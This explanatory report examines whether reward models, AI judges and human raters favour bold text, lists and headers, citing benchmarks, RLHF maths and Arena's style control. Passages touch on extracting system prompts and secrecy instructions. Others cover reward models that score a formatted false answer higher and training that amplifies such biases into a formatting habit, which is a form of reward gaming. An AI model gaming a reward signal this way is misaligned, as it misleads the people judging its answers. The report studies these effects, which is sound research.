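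Formatting rules depend on single words, so a summary that would do for most purposes can lose their meaning. Anthropic loosened its rule by changing it from allowing lists that are "essential" to allowing those that "help", but a model summarising either version might write "use lists when needed". The layout of an extracted prompt is also unreliable evidence, since the model may have added the headings. Matching copies from different people are more convincing, because a model that paraphrases is unlikely to choose the same words every time.

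Grok is also an easy case because xAI doesn't protect its prompts. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company explains that users should be able to see them. Other prompts include an instruction to keep them secret, which could make an extraction less complete. But when xAI released the code of its coding tool, Grok Build, in 2026, Willison found such an instruction in the prompt for the tool's subagents, the helper models that take on parts of a task, though not in the main prompt.

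Officially published prompts can also have gaps. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noted that this line did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

These Grok 3 texts are more useful for judging extraction than for judging xAI's formatting preferences, because the lines that can be matched across them are about tools. The evidence for Gemini is weaker, because any prompt attributed to the app is an extraction with no official version to check it against.

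### What the comparison can show

| Text | Date | What it is for | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 prompt | April–May 2025 | xAI's app | Opening lines deal with tools, not layout |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 27 October 2025 | Training target | Display only: Markdown by default |
| OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.5 | By April 2026 | Developers' prompts | Less: plain paragraphs, lists "sparingly" |
| OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 | Undated | Developers' prompts | No specific advice on lists or headers |
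| OpenAI's advice on GPT-6 Astra, from TechFeed | By September 2026 | Developers' prompts | Less: paragraphs by default, few nested lists |
| OpenAI's revised Model Spec | 29 October 2026 | Training target | Most style guidance retired; style follows preferences |
| Gemini prompt | Unpublished as of April 2026 | Google's app | Unknown |

These texts contain no clear general instruction to use more headings, tables or bullets. The sharpest contrast is from autumn 2025, when OpenAI made Markdown the default and Anthropic told Claude to use the minimum formatting needed for a clear answer. But OpenAI's rule was a target for training, while Anthropic's was an instruction for one app. ChatGPT's unpublished prompt could have limited formatting in the same way.

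Suppose two real app prompts did conflict, with one company asking for fewer lists and the other for more. Even if raters everywhere like formatted answers, both companies could still want the same kind of product. A company has a reason to ask for fewer lists when its model, without a prompt, uses them more often than the company wants, and to ask for more when the model uses them less often. If both companies want lists in 40% of answers, but one has a model that uses them in 70% by default and the other has a model that uses them in 20%, they will write opposite rules.

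Two companies with similar raters can still have a different *d*, because they may use different example answers, or only one may correct for formatting bias. Opposite rules are evidence of product choice only if the two models format about equally often on the same questions without system prompts.

Matching rules are ambiguous evidence too. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older rules for Claude both call for prose in reports, explanations and documentation, and both make an exception for users who want a list. Both models may have had the same habit, or both companies may have heard the same complaints from readers. OpenAI may also have borrowed from Anthropic, whose ban for reports had been public for most of a year. The resemblance is the only evidence of borrowing, but if it happened, the two rules reflect only one company's judgement.

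To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the full prompt each app uses and each model's rate of formatting on the same questions without a system prompt. It would also help to know whether each product can display Markdown and how closely each model follows instructions, since a model that follows them less closely needs a stronger rule to reach the same result. For OpenAI, the largest gap in the evidence is the app's prompt. The company could be recommending plain paragraphs to developers while telling ChatGPT to do something else.

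## Do reward models and AI judges favour heavy formatting, and do trained models pick it up?

In tests on open models, many reward models and AI judges score an answer higher for bold text or lists when the wording is otherwise the same, and models trained on such scores format more. The preference for bold is more consistent than the preference for lists, which varies with the judge and the question. One leading reward model shows almost no preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts.

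### How a mild preference becomes a habit

For each pair of answers a labeller has compared, a reward model's training tries to lower this loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is an answer's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of z. If the chosen answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13, compared with 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points more.

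Suppose labellers compare many pairs that differ only in layout and pick the formatted answer 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the reward model also gives the formatted answer a 60% chance of winning. That requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The standard objective is to maximise

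average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The drift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. In the ideal new model, the probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by about 58. If a model formatted 30% of its answers before training, its odds rise from 0.43 to about 25, so it now formats 96% of them. The labellers preferred formatting only 60% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, the model would format 39% of its answers.

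The calculation assumes that formatted and plain answers are equally good on average, that the score gap is the same for every question, and that training reaches the ideal solution. Real training usually stops well short of that solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. In one experiment described below, β started at 0.01, which would multiply the odds by more than 10^17, but the trained model wrote most of its answers without bold.

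A labeller may choose the formatted answer 60% of the time, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If it always scored the formatted answer 0.41 higher, it would rank that answer first in every pair. A win rate near 100% is therefore a sign of a consistent preference, which may still be weak.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and correct, while the other was longer, used bold text, and invented an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer a win probability of only 50.4%.

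### The same answer with and without formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* examined GPT-4's choices as the judge in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a reference model. Bold text appeared in 43% of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 17% of those it rejected. For lists, the figures were 62% and 50%. The preferred answers were also 36% longer on average, so GPT-4 could have chosen them for their length or extra content.

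The researchers therefore built pairs of answers with matching content. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and generated answers with seven open models. They selected answers that contained a certain pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each with the pattern removed. This test covers six of the study's seven patterns, all except length, with 200 pairs for each. A judge with no bias for or against the pattern would pick the original about half the time.

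The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge favoured the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
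| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general-purpose model used as a judge. The others are open models that score or compare answers. Zephyr-Beta is a chat model trained with DPO, and the researchers calculated its score for each answer from how much more likely it was to produce that answer than the model it was trained from.

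Six of the seven judges favoured bold, five of them in at least 89% of pairs. Five favoured lists, although less uniformly. The share of pairs in which a judge favoured emojis ranged from 15% for FsfairX to 97% for Skywork-Critic. Some judges disfavour certain kinds of decoration, so a general preference for more formatting doesn't describe the judges well.

A few of these numbers are uncertain because the paper's main table doesn't match its separate breakdown of wins, ties and losses. Zephyr-Beta's win rate for lists is 50% in the table but 82% in the breakdown, so it could have either no preference for lists or a strong one. The breakdown also implies win rates of 71% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists and 98.75% for Skywork-Critic on bold, but these corrections change little.

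The breakdown also shows that GPT-4 Turbo preferred lists less strongly than its win rate suggests. It called 53% of the list pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. It called only 19% of the bold-text pairs a tie.

Formatting can also outweigh a difference in quality. The paper includes two cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then preferred A once it had extra formatting. In one, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and the researchers considered B slightly more rigorous. In the other, a question about the last word ever spoken, the reformatted A had even lost a sentence from the original. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

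OffsetBias-RM shows that correcting one bias can leave another in place. Its developers trained FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, but they did not explicitly target formatting. The win rate for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. ArmoRM, which was trained to score several aspects of an answer separately, was neutral about lists but favoured bold in 98% of pairs.

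### Where people agree with the reward models

A judge that prefers lists may only be reflecting what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of models and people on the same pairs of answers. It studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate it. To exaggerate structure, for example, it turned a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered series. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Rewriting can also change an answer in other ways, such as fixing its grammar, so comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those changes with the effect of the feature.

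For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a preference dataset from the AI developer Skywork, and three commercial models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured how often each model favoured the exaggerated version and how often its choice differed from the human majority's.

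Across all five features, models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Models favoured the structured answer 89.5% of the time, the highest preference rate the researchers highlight, and people mostly chose the lists too. Structure also caused the least disagreement between reward models and people, at roughly 13–15%, while for jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time.

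If the two versions have the same content, both the people and the reward models in this test had a formatting bias. The reward models had learned the people's preference fairly accurately. A company that told its assistant to avoid lists would then be overruling raters like these, rather than correcting a reward model's error about their preferences.

However, the questions may have favoured lists. The structure pairs came from single-sentence questions asked on Chatbot Arena, and many short questions have answers that divide naturally into points. The study did not test long conversations, where repeated lists might become tiresome.

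Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference in 2,500 examples from the Skywork training data. When only one of two answers was structured, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The pairs also differed in other ways, and structured answers may have won partly because they were more complete. If the pairs had differed only in structure, 65.5% would give a score gap of 0.64, larger than in the worked example.

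A small imbalance in the training data can create a strong preference. The UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 labelled, has lists in 35% of preferred answers and 28% of rejected ones. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model trained on pairs from UltraFeedback favoured lists in 92.5% of matched pairs and bold in 89%. Zephyr-Beta was trained on a version of the same dataset but favoured bold in only 37.5%, so the data doesn't fully determine the preference.

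### Is it the Markdown or the length?

Formatted answers are usually longer, and some well-known tests of "style bias" measure both at once. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, created a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with one containing an error. Each comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Matching every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, grouped into three levels:

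- Easy: the correct answer has the richer style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect answer has the richer style.

The best reward model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones. Random guessing would get 50%. On Hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred the wrong solution when that solution had the richer style.

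Only one of the three Hard comparisons sets plain text against Markdown at the same level of detail, and even there the lengths differ. In the chat questions, detailed correct answers in plain text average 351 tokens, while incorrect Markdown answers average 489. In the safety questions, correct answers average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without. GPT-4o had instructions to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but it must have cut some of the wording too, because symbols alone can't account for more than half the text.

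Shinoda and colleagues give a good estimate of how much length matters. They applied an existing correction to FsfairX that estimates the effect of length on the score and subtracts it, but does not account for formatting. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on the Hard comparisons and fell from 88% to 60% on the Easy ones. Markdown versions tend to be longer, so the correction also penalises some formatting indirectly. Still, a low Hard score is weak evidence of a preference for headers or bullets in particular.

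The paper's method targets bold text, along with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. It finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity most closely tracks each feature, then fixes those neurons at their typical values. This didn't change accuracy on pairs where the better answer had less bold text, but the scores suggest there were only a handful of such pairs, too few to show whether the method reduces a bias towards bold.

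### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

Better training data can remove most of the problem that RM-Bench measures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 49.3% on the Hard comparisons. A newer one of the same size scored 86.5%, and a variant trained on more data scored 93.5%. The developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The base model also mattered, as the version built on Qwen3-8B scored only 70.1%.

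Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested the newer model that had scored 86.5%. They had three language models from different companies make small edits to answers, each adding or removing one feature, and measured the average change in reward. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 requests for how-to guides on everyday tasks.

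| Feature added | Change in reward, broad prompts | Change in reward, how-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Link | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

On broad prompts, bold was the only feature with a clear positive effect. Its effect of +0.39 is almost the same as the gap in the worked example and corresponds to a win probability of about 60%. The effect of lists was indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of ±0.14. Emojis lowered an answer's score by more than two points.

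For how-to guides, a list added 2.30 points, which corresponds to a win probability of 91%. Preferring lists may be reasonable for instructions. Training a model on these scores would strongly reward lists in recipes and repair guides, but would barely reward them across the broad mixture.

The result for bold is compatible with the high RM-Bench score because one answer in RM-Bench contains an error, and a reward model can penalise that error heavily while still giving a small bonus for bold. The bonus matters more in training when the assistant produces several answers of similar quality and the top score depends on layout.

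The same study found that when users asked the assistant for its opinion on politics, the reward model tended to give higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, almost always preferred normal spacing. Few people would ask for triple spaces, so a reward model can learn to favour formatting that its labellers probably never preferred.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the same Skywork model, for length bias. They compared short and long correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 477 words, with an incorrect solution. An older model showed the traditional bias, choosing the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length.

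Fein and colleagues measured whether rewards depend on how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. They found weak correlations, averaging about 0.1 in size, though for some models they were as large as 0.2 to 0.4. The study did not test Markdown directly. Layout could be part of the resemblance, but so could vocabulary and sentence structure. Length and bold text need separate tests because the Skywork model can penalise a long answer for its length and still reward its bold text.

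### What happens when a model trains on biased scores

To test whether the bias reaches the assistant, *From Lists to Emojis* first created reward models with a known bias. It took UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer had clearly scored higher and removed every example containing bold text or lists. It then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

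| Pairs added, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

Each figure in the table comes from a reward model trained with only that kind of pair added to its data. In this dataset, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few may have been enough because the researchers had removed every other example with the same formatting, so nothing in the data suggested that a bold answer could be worse. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers sometimes lose, which should weaken the effect of a few biased pairs.

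The researchers then used these reward models in several ways, the simplest being best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The answering model does not change. They used Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already formatted heavily, with a reward model biased towards both bold and lists. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

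These increases are modest given how many answers the reward model could choose from. Either other qualities usually mattered more to the score, or for many prompts nearly all the candidates had the same layout. The shares also rose with the reward model that had no biased pairs added.

DPO had a similar effect. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-it write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, scored them, and trained the model to favour the best over the worst. Bold and lists increased with all four reward models, including the one with no biased pairs added. Deleting formatted examples from the reward model's data therefore did not stop the assistant from formatting more. Better answers may have had more formatting, in which case training on a neutral judge's scores would also have increased it.

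The largest changes came in a second experiment, which began with a model that had learned only from example answers and almost never used bold. The researchers compared three training methods, all using the reward model biased towards both bold and lists. In offline DPO, the model wrote all its answers before training started. In iterative DPO, it trained in three rounds, writing new answers before each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps scoring new answers during training.

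The last two rows of the table show the researchers' measurements of two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using reward models built on more preference data. The MATH column gives accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| Offline DPO, biased reward model | 4.2% | 44.8% | 31.4% |
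| Iterative DPO, biased reward model | 26.9% | 55.6% | 30.7% |
| PPO, biased reward model | 22.7% | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 30.9% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.85% | 57.4% | 30.6% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common, while the MATH score rose by less than one percentage point. The methods that kept collecting new answers also increased bold much more than offline DPO did. In each round, the model had already moved towards the formatting the reward model favoured, and the next comparisons could push it further.

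The other teams' models are the most relevant to ordinary training because those teams had not added biased pairs to demonstrate the effect. Their models still used far more bold and about twice as many lists as the starting model. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since some of the new lists may have improved the answers, but it shows that standard preference training can produce heavy formatting even when nobody intends it.

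The models' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 10.2% to 33.1% after iterative DPO. Some of this gain could come from formatting rather than better answers, because AlpacaEval's judge is a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold in nearly 90% of the matched pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained four reward models on different datasets, then used each one to train an assistant with PPO. The reward models that did best on RM-Bench's Hard chat questions produced assistants whose benchmark scores depended less on length and Markdown. With only four models, the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the other experiments.

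These experiments used open models, most with about 8 billion parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own preference data, so their reward models may be more or less biased than the open ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Claude and GPT-4o as judges, which doesn't show how either company scored answers during training.

### Removing the bias before training

Developers can reduce formatting bias in the reward model instead of instructing the finished assistant to format less. The crudest way is to delete every training pair that contains formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, this removed 57% of the data. The resulting reward model had almost no bias for or against bold and lists, but it was worse at recognising good answers. Its accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

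A better approach was to train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. Training penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of list items. Developers can then discard the formatting score. The best version of the method cut the win rate for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions rose slightly, to 72.8%, so reducing the bias did not require a less capable reward model.

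The repair also changed how the reward model ranked eight assistants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fell from second to fifth.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to still prefer the answer people had chosen. Average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on structure, which covers the use of lists, rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, so training them against lists moved them away from human judgement.

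Another option is to keep the data but change how much each pair counts. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, then gave more weight to pairs that should help on the Hard comparisons. Accuracy on those rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but on the Easy comparisons it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. On the Normal comparisons, where style can't help or hurt, it fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new weights made the reward model less dependent on style but no better at spotting errors.

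## Do human raters favour heavy formatting once length is accounted for?

People who compare chatbots' answers favour formatted ones only slightly when length is equal, though they clearly favour longer ones. Estimates from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, imply that when two models are equally strong, a noticeably longer answer wins about 56% of votes. An answer of the same length with noticeably more headers, lists and bold wins about 52%. These figures come from ordinary votes rather than experiments that change only the layout, so the true effect of formatting could be larger or smaller.

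### How Arena separates style from strength

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. It ranks chatbots using the Bradley–Terry model, which counts a win with a long, heavily formatted answer the same as a win with a more accurate one.

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced *style control*, which adds four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

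As before, s is a model's score and σ turns a score gap into a probability. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens, headers, bold passages or list items. Each γ is a coefficient for how much that difference matters to voters. LMSYS calculates the differences as proportions:

z = normalised (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a 20-token gap count for more between short answers than between long ones. Before normalising, the result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

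The regression estimates the models' scores and the four coefficients together, choosing the values that best predict the votes. It can separate the effect of formatting from a model's score because each model's formatting varies between answers. If a model wins more often when it uses more bullets than its opponent, the list coefficient rises, but if it wins just as often without the extra bullets, the regression attributes those wins to its score.

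The formula is poorly suited to detecting a dislike of *heavy* formatting. When one answer has no bullets, the proportion is 1 whether the other has one bullet or forty. If voters liked five bullets but disliked forty, the regression would average the two reactions into one small coefficient.

### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. When it controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude rose.

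| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change with both controls. On hard prompts it rose one place, from fourth to third.

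The ranks can exaggerate the effect. Five models shared sixth place in the original ranking, so a few points could move any of them several places. The coefficients are a better guide to the effect's size. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and added two features, the number of emojis and the tone of the answer.

| Analysis | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
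|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| 2024, Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 2025, both, with emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the Markdown effects were "second order". In the first three rows, the Markdown coefficients add up to 0.211 without length in the model and 0.074, about a third as much, with it. The length coefficient barely changes when Markdown is added. Most of the apparent preference for lists in 2024 was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

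Emojis had almost no effect on voters' choices in 2025, with a coefficient of −0.004, whereas some of the reward models strongly favoured emojis and others strongly penalised them. Tone mattered about as much to voters as layout. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, the same as headers, and a negative tone had a coefficient of −0.043.

### From coefficients to votes

To turn a coefficient into a win rate, one has to know what a single unit of the feature is. LMSYS writes "normalize" in its formula without defining it. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, which would make one unit a typical gap between two answers. On that reading, and with two equally strong models, the 2025 coefficients give:

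- Length, one unit more: σ(0.238) = 56%, or about 41 Elo points.
- Headers, lists and bold, one unit more of each: σ(0.063) = 51.6%, or about 11 Elo points.

The preference for formatting is small whether or not answers can differ by more than one unit. If an answer with headers, lists and bold differed from a completely plain one by two units on each feature, it would win 53% of the time. If LMSYS's normalising left the proportions as they were, one unit would be the largest possible difference, and the formatted answer would win at most 51.6% of the time.

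Training can amplify even a small preference. In the earlier amplification formula, a 60% preference for formatted answers raised their share from 30% to 96%. With the same penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.1), a score gap of 0.063 raises their share from 30% to about 44%. A preference too weak for most voters to notice could therefore make a model format visibly more often, though not in nearly every answer.

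However, a model that starts using lists usually also writes more, and training rewards the extra length too. The Markdown-only coefficients from 2024 roughly measure this combined effect, since they include the effect of the length that tends to come with formatting. A gap of 0.211 would raise the share from 30% to 78%. Much of a formatting habit could therefore come from a preference for length.

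These percentages are not forecasts for a real model. They hold only if the formula's earlier assumptions are true and a reward model learns exactly the average taste of Arena's voters. Companies hire their own labellers and may tell them how to judge layout, whereas Arena's voters choose however they like.

### Scale AI's Showdown

A second set of votes comes from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, runs a chat app in which registered users talk to a model of their choice. Now and then, in the middle of an ordinary conversation, the app shows two answers to the user's latest message, one from the current model and one from a rival, without naming the models.

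The users' median age is 31, and nearly 89% have at least some university education. About a third live in Asia and a quarter in North America. About 60% have voted in three comparisons or fewer. Only 12% of the users' prompts are about coding.

Longer answers won far more often in the raw results. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (The two figures are compatible if about 13% of such comparisons were ties.) But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, a very large gap for a chat, and the raw figures don't adjust for the strength of the models. An answer that much shorter may have left out what the user needed.

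Scale AI then added differences in token count, total Markdown elements and loading time as features in its own Bradley–Terry regression. Users favoured answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and, surprisingly, slower to load. As on Arena, length changed the ranking more than Markdown did. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while controlling for Markdown moved only one of the 13 models by more than two places.

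That model was OpenAI's o3, which rose from ninth to fifth. Through the API, o3 and the smaller o4-mini often answered without Markdown, and Scale AI used those answers without asking for formatting. o4-mini ranked twelfth without style control, and the Markdown control raised its score but not its rank. With all three controls, o3 was back in ninth place, so missing formatting doesn't fully explain its position.

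The same two models formatted heavily on Arena. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study of Arena's votes, found tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers, far more than in answers from Anthropic's models. The two sites may have used different settings or instructions. Arena's voters also liked o3 better than Showdown's did. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a ranking without style control put o3 fourth, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas on Showdown an earlier version of Flash came well ahead of o3.

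We would expect this reversal if formatting helped o3 on Arena and its absence hurt on Showdown. The comparison is rough, since the two sites have different users, prompts and competing models. It also concerns answers with little or no formatting in an app built to display formatting, and people may dislike an unbroken block of text without wanting a header on every paragraph.

### Llama 4 Maverick

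In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened its policy.

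The experimental version of Maverick did well in the raw votes and came ninth in the LMArena ranking that placed o3 fourth. Chen and colleagues found that it dropped when they controlled for style and tone, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. On Showdown, where Scale AI tested Maverick against a different set of models, it came last of 13 before style control and twelfth after.

Meta had also tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release, according to research quoted by Willison. Picking the best of 27 favours variants with traits voters like, even if nobody decided to add bullets or exclamation marks, as well as variants that scored well by chance. Willison said that bulleted lists tend to do better on Arena, but he gave no figures, and the list coefficient is small once the regression includes length.

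In its statement, Arena didn't specify what Meta had customised. The experimental model could have gained votes through the layout, length or cheerful tone of its answers, and the drop that Chen and colleagues report combines any effects of all three. Although the episode is good evidence that Meta tuned a model to please voters, it is weak evidence that Meta used Markdown to do so.

### Style control in 2026

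Arena still controls for style. Its *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of the Bradley–Terry ratings. In 2026 Arena released its leaderboard history, which includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

According to an August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the plain ranking the default for web search because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The wording implies that the style-controlled ranking was already the default for chat, and no entry up to 26 October 2026 reverses that.

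Arena has since added terms to its regression for two other biases. Both appeared in votes it started counting in May 2026, from conversations that began with a single model and later became a comparison. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena doesn't explain the second bias, but it could partly come from voters preferring answers that look like the earlier replies.

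The most recent style coefficients published with exact values are from April 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the coefficients as fairly stable over time.

Caoui compared Arena's answers from summer 2024 with those from spring and summer 2025. The average number of bold passages rose from 6.2 to 18, and the average number of bullets from 5 to 14.5. Answers also doubled in length, so formatting per word rose by a little under half. Stable coefficients don't prove that voters welcomed the increase, because the regression uses the proportional difference between the two answers in a pair, which stays the same if both have three times as many bullets as before.

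An independent analysis of the 2025 votes found that more bullets slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning. Andy Liu (2026), in *chatbot arena analysis*, a post on his personal blog, used a regression to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 11 features of the text, without the models' identities. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, the regression ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time. Word count was by far the best predictor, followed by bold and paragraph structure.

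Liu then looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, word count lost about three quarters of its effect, while paragraphs and bullets mattered more. He concluded that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

That overstates Liu's result. In close battles, the style features ranked the winner higher only 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model names did worse, at 53%, but Liu had selected battles between about equally strong models, so the names could hardly have helped. Equally strong models can also write answers of very different quality to the same question. For example, one might refuse, and refusals are usually short and have few bullets.

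### What ordinary votes can't separate

LMSYS and Chen et al. both note that their analyses are observational, because nobody assigned the formatting at random. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The same could be true of layout, since a model that has understood a four-part question is more likely to write four headed sections. A voter who prefers that answer may be rewarding the understanding rather than the headings.

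Models also determine which answers contain lists. If they mostly use lists for recipes and comparisons, the list coefficient measures how voters react to lists in those answers. Voters might react differently to a list in an answer about a friend's divorce, but the regression would contain few such cases.

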